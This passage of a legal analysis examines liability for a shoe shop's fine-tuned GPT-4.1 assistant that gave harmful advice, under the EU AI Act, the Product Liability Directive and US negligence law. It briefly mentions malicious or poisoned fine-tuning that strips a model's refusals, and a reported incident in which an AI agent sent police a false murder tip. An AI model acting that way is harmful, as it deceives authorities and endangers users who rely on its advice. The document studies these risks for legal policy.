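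Under the agreement, a customer is responsible for its uploads no matter who wrote them, so the careless shop and the deceived one are treated the same. The deceived shop would have to try to recover its losses from its contractor. A malicious owner would also lose the protection of the cap, and OpenAI could suspend the account and keep the abusive content as evidence. But OpenAI would have little chance of collecting from a customer who has no money or gave a false name.

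### Who is the provider under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act lets regulators fine companies that break its rules, but it doesn't compensate victims. It requires providers of general-purpose models, such as GPT-4.1, to document their models and give information to businesses that build on them. Providers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, must also test for serious dangers, reduce them and report incidents.

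Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a customer who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. If the customer can't find out or estimate the original model's training computation, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ for any other.

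The shoe shop would be far below either limit. Suppose the base model has a trillion weights, and the shop's 2,000 conversations average 300 tokens each. Three passes through the file process 1.8 million tokens. The training takes about 1.1 × 10¹⁹ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. The limit for a model with systemic risk is about 300,000 times as high.

The amount of computation used in fine-tuning is a poor measure of lost safety, since a handful of harmful examples can undo a model's refusals. A regulator could argue that such a change significantly affects systemic risk even though it took little training. But according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, customers become providers only in exceptional cases, when they exceed the one-third limit. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

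OpenAI might be considered the one modifying the model anyway. The Commission says in a footnote that who counts as modifying a model depends on the circumstances, and that control of the weights may be an important factor when fine-tuning happens through an API. Since OpenAI keeps the weights, it would probably remain the model's provider in all three versions of the case, while the shop could be the provider of the AI system it built around the model.

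The Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines since August 2, 2026, but providers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and plans to retire it before that deadline.

A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, did not change the one-third guideline. It was published on July 24, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), and took effect on July 27, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the Act. Its main delay is to the rules for high-risk systems, which now start on December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The shoe assistant is unlikely to be high-risk, but a model that the shop fine-tuned to choose between job applicants probably would be.

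The amendment's introduction also clarifies that the EU's AI Office alone supervises most systems built by the developer of the underlying model (European Parliament and Council, 2026). The shop and OpenAI are separate companies, so a national authority would normally supervise the assistant, while the Commission would supervise GPT-4.1.

### What the Code of Practice adds

Providers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, so it would place no duties on the shop. Signatories accept that they will often need to use at least state-of-the-art methods to assess and reduce risk.

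Two law firms, Gilbert + Tobin and BCLP, have summarised the measures that affect access. Gilbert + Tobin describe one in which a provider first gives registered users API access, then opens the model further after successful monitoring. BCLP also list filtering training data and giving other companies tools to reduce risk. These are examples of safeguards that may suit a particular model, not fixed requirements for every fine-tuning service. A provider could apply them to fine-tuning by admitting a few customers first, as Microsoft does with GPT-5, or by giving customers tests to check their own models.

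### Defective software in the EU

The woman's best claim in the EU may be under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive. She would have to prove that the product was defective, that she was injured and that the defect caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless. As corrected in May 2026, the directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026.

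A directive takes effect through national laws. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on December 4 that Austria's government had not yet sent its bill to implement the directive to parliament. A person normally can't sue a private company directly under a directive, so an Austrian victim might have to rely on older law until the bill passes.

The directive counts software as a product. According to its introduction, this includes AI systems that people use through the cloud but excludes information, such as the content of an e-book. The shop could therefore argue that advice, not a defective product, hurt the woman. In 2021, under the previous directive, the Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product merely because it had printed inaccurate health advice. The woman could reply that the software produced this advice in answer to her question and that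 nobody wrote it for publication. She could add that software that gives dangerous answers isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect. Her reply seems stronger the more the fault lies in how the model behaves, but no court has yet applied the new directive to a chatbot.

If the assistant is a product, the shop is a manufacturer because it presents the assistant under its own name. *Agents IA* (ActuIA, 2026) reaches the same conclusion about companies that sell AI agents under their own brand. OpenAI could be liable too, as the manufacturer of a defective component, and the woman could then claim the full amount from either company.

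Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes its manufacturer. A change is substantial if it meets the threshold in product safety rules. If those rules set no threshold, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment, and must also create or increase a hazard. A company that sells fine-tuning expects customers to change its models, so it would struggle to argue that an ordinary change was unforeseen.

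Control matters even more. A modification is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer performs or authorises it, and OpenAI runs the training itself. OpenAI therefore couldn't escape liability just by showing that GPT-4.1 was safe before training on the shop's file changed it. A shop that downloaded an open model and trained it alone would find it harder to hold the original developer liable.

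OpenAI would still have two serious defences:

- **The shop's instructions.** The maker of a component isn't liable if the defect is attributable to the finished product's design or to instructions from that product's manufacturer. OpenAI could argue that the training file was such an instruction. The woman could answer that OpenAI tested the resulting model and released it.
- **The limits of knowledge.** A manufacturer isn't liable if the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. A provider couldn't rely on this merely because its own checks missed the defect, since a published method might have found it.

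Because liability doesn't depend on fault, the three versions differ less than they would under a negligence rule. The careless shop and the malicious owner are both liable, and the owner may also face criminal charges. The deceived shop is liable too, because a third party's act doesn't reduce what a manufacturer owes the victim, but the shop could then seek repayment from the contractor. OpenAI's position is similar in all three versions, although its argument about instructions is probably strongest where the shop wrote the bad replies itself.

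No contract can limit the woman's rights under the directive. The companies can still seek repayment from each other under national law, so the indemnity in OpenAI's agreement may determine which company finally pays.

If the woman presents a plausible case, the court must order a company to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting trade secrets where necessary. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely. But some evidence may no longer exist, because she generally has up to ten years to sue and OpenAI's agreement provides for deleting most customer content within 30 days after the contract ends.

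The directive covers injury, damage to private property and loss of private data. It doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial loss. If the assistant had lied to the woman about a refund, or treated customers from the south of the city unfairly, she would need another legal basis for her claim. The providers' published tests are also poorly designed to find these harms.

### Negligence in the United States

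In the United States, state law governs most injury claims. To win a negligence claim, the woman would have to show that the company owed her a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused her injury.

Judge Learned Hand gave a well-known test of reasonable care in 1947. A company is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

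B < P × L

Here, P is the probability of the harm that the precaution would have prevented. Suppose one fine-tuning job in 1,000 is harmful. The combined audits described earlier cost about $11 a job and catch about half of the harmful ones, so each audit has a 0.05% chance of stopping a harmful job. By Hand's test, a provider that skips the audit is careless if a harmful job does more than $22,000 of damage on average (11/0.0005). This leaves out the cost of false alarms, which could be large. Juries rarely do this calculation, but they might make the comparison informally.

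The woman's lawyers could also compare OpenAI's checks with those of its competitors. Following common practice helps a defendant but doesn't rule out liability. In 1932, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for not carrying working radios, although most of the industry didn't carry them either. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the EU's voluntary Code of Practice as a minimum standard that may shape expectations elsewhere. An American court wouldn't have to follow it, but a lawyer could cite it as evidence of what careful companies do.

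Screening is therefore evidence of reasonable care, although it can count against the provider. If OpenAI had audited the shop's model, received a high risk score and released it without further review, the woman could use the score to show that OpenAI knew of the danger. OpenAI could answer that only about one in 19 flagged jobs was harmful in the earlier example, but the jury would be judging a model that had hurt someone.

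Stanford HAI recommended in 2024 that providers warn customers that fine-tuning may weaken a model's safeguards, because customers who relied on the base model's safety could face liability themselves. A provider that had given a clear warning would have a better defence against the shop, though not necessarily against the woman, who never saw it.

The three versions differ much more under negligence than under the EU's directive:

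| | The shop | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Careless customer | Probably liable, since it could have read or tested its data | Liable if reasonable checks would have caught the problem |
| Malicious customer | The owner is liable for intentional harm | May argue that the owner's crime was the real cause |
| Poisoned supply | Liable only if it was careless in choosing or checking the contractor | Liable if reasonable checks would have caught the problem |

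In the malicious case, courts are less willing to excuse a company if the crime was the kind its precautions should have guarded against. Researchers have published attacks on fine-tuning services since 2023, so OpenAI could hardly claim that this one was unforeseeable. It could more convincingly argue that no reasonable check would have found the bad advice.

Many states also hold manufacturers liable for some product defects without proof of negligence, but courts have not settled whether a chatbot is a product. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against Character.AI proceed insofar as they concerned the app's design rather than ideas or expressions within it. A claim over the waterproofing advice could fall into either category.

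### The debate over strict liability

Strict liability means a company must pay for harm it causes even if it was careful. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) gives the example of a tiger's owner, who in many places must compensate anyone the animal hurts. Kahn links the idea's growing support in October 2026 to a series of incidents in which AI agents acted on their own. In one, an Anthropic agent sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder.

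Supporters of strict liability argue that AI companies know most about the risks and can do most to reduce them, while an injured person has little chance of proving what went wrong inside a closed model. Kahn says strict liability might not work, could restrict open-source AI, and might push AI companies into their customers' markets. The last of these could affect the shoe shop directly. If OpenAI had to pay for every mistake by a customer's assistant, it might prefer to sell shops a standard assistant that it controlled completely.

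The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people sue AI developers under federal product liability rules. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a narrower scheme for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. A scheme limited to such attacks wouldn't cover other harms caused by fine-tuned models.

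The EU is having a similar debate about claims that the product directive leaves out. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, arguing that AI companies should answer for harm as other manufacturers do. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules. But the AI Act wouldn't compensate the woman, and the product directive wouldn't cover her if she had lost only money. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) also describes the difficulty of assigning responsibility when several companies contribute to one system.

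### Would liability improve screening?

A provider that pays nothing for the harm its customers' models do has little financial reason to look for it, beyond protecting its reputation. Strict liability would give it a stronger reason, and how much stronger depends on the damage a harmful job does. The table uses the earlier example of 10,000 jobs, ten of them harmful, with an $11 audit that catches half of the harmful ones. It assumes that the provider pays for all the damage and again leaves out the cost of false alarms.

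| Average damage per harmful job | Provider's cost without audits | Provider's cost with audits | Cost per job with audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $100,000 | $160,000 | $16 |
| $100,000 | $1 million | $610,000 | $61 |
| $10 million | $100 million | $50.1 million | About $5,010 |

In the first row, the provider would save money by skipping the audits and paying for the damage. In the second, it would audit, and it could pass on the $61 by raising the price of a $120 job by about half. In the third, it would also want to audit, but few shoe shops would pay an extra $5,010 to train an assistant, so the provider would probably close the service or keep only its largest customers.

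Both sides could be right about different kinds of harm. Liability for ordinary injuries would probably improve screening without ending fine-tuning, while liability for rare disasters could make fine-tuning unavailable to small customers. Better checks would reduce this conflict, because a provider that caught 95% of harmful jobs would pay a tenth as much for the rest. OpenAI gave other reasons for closing its fine-tuning service, so the closure doesn't support either side.

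Liability could discourage providers from looking for hidden misalignment, especially under a negligence rule. A risk score on file can become evidence against the provider, which gives it a reason to run fewer audits or keep fewer records. It could use confidentiality as a respectable excuse for doing so. Under strict liability, the provider owes the same compensation whether or not it knew of the danger, so it gains nothing from ignorance and can save money by finding harmful models early. It could still face punitive damages if it ignored a clear warning.

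The EU's directive falls between the two. A provider can't avoid liability by choosing not to look for defects, because the test is whether science could have discovered the defect. But a provider has to disclose only the evidence it has, so a provider that kept no audit reports would have none to disclose. A law could correct this by requiring providers to keep a basic record of each audit, and by letting them cite a properly run audit as evidence of care even when the audit failed to flag the model that caused the injury.
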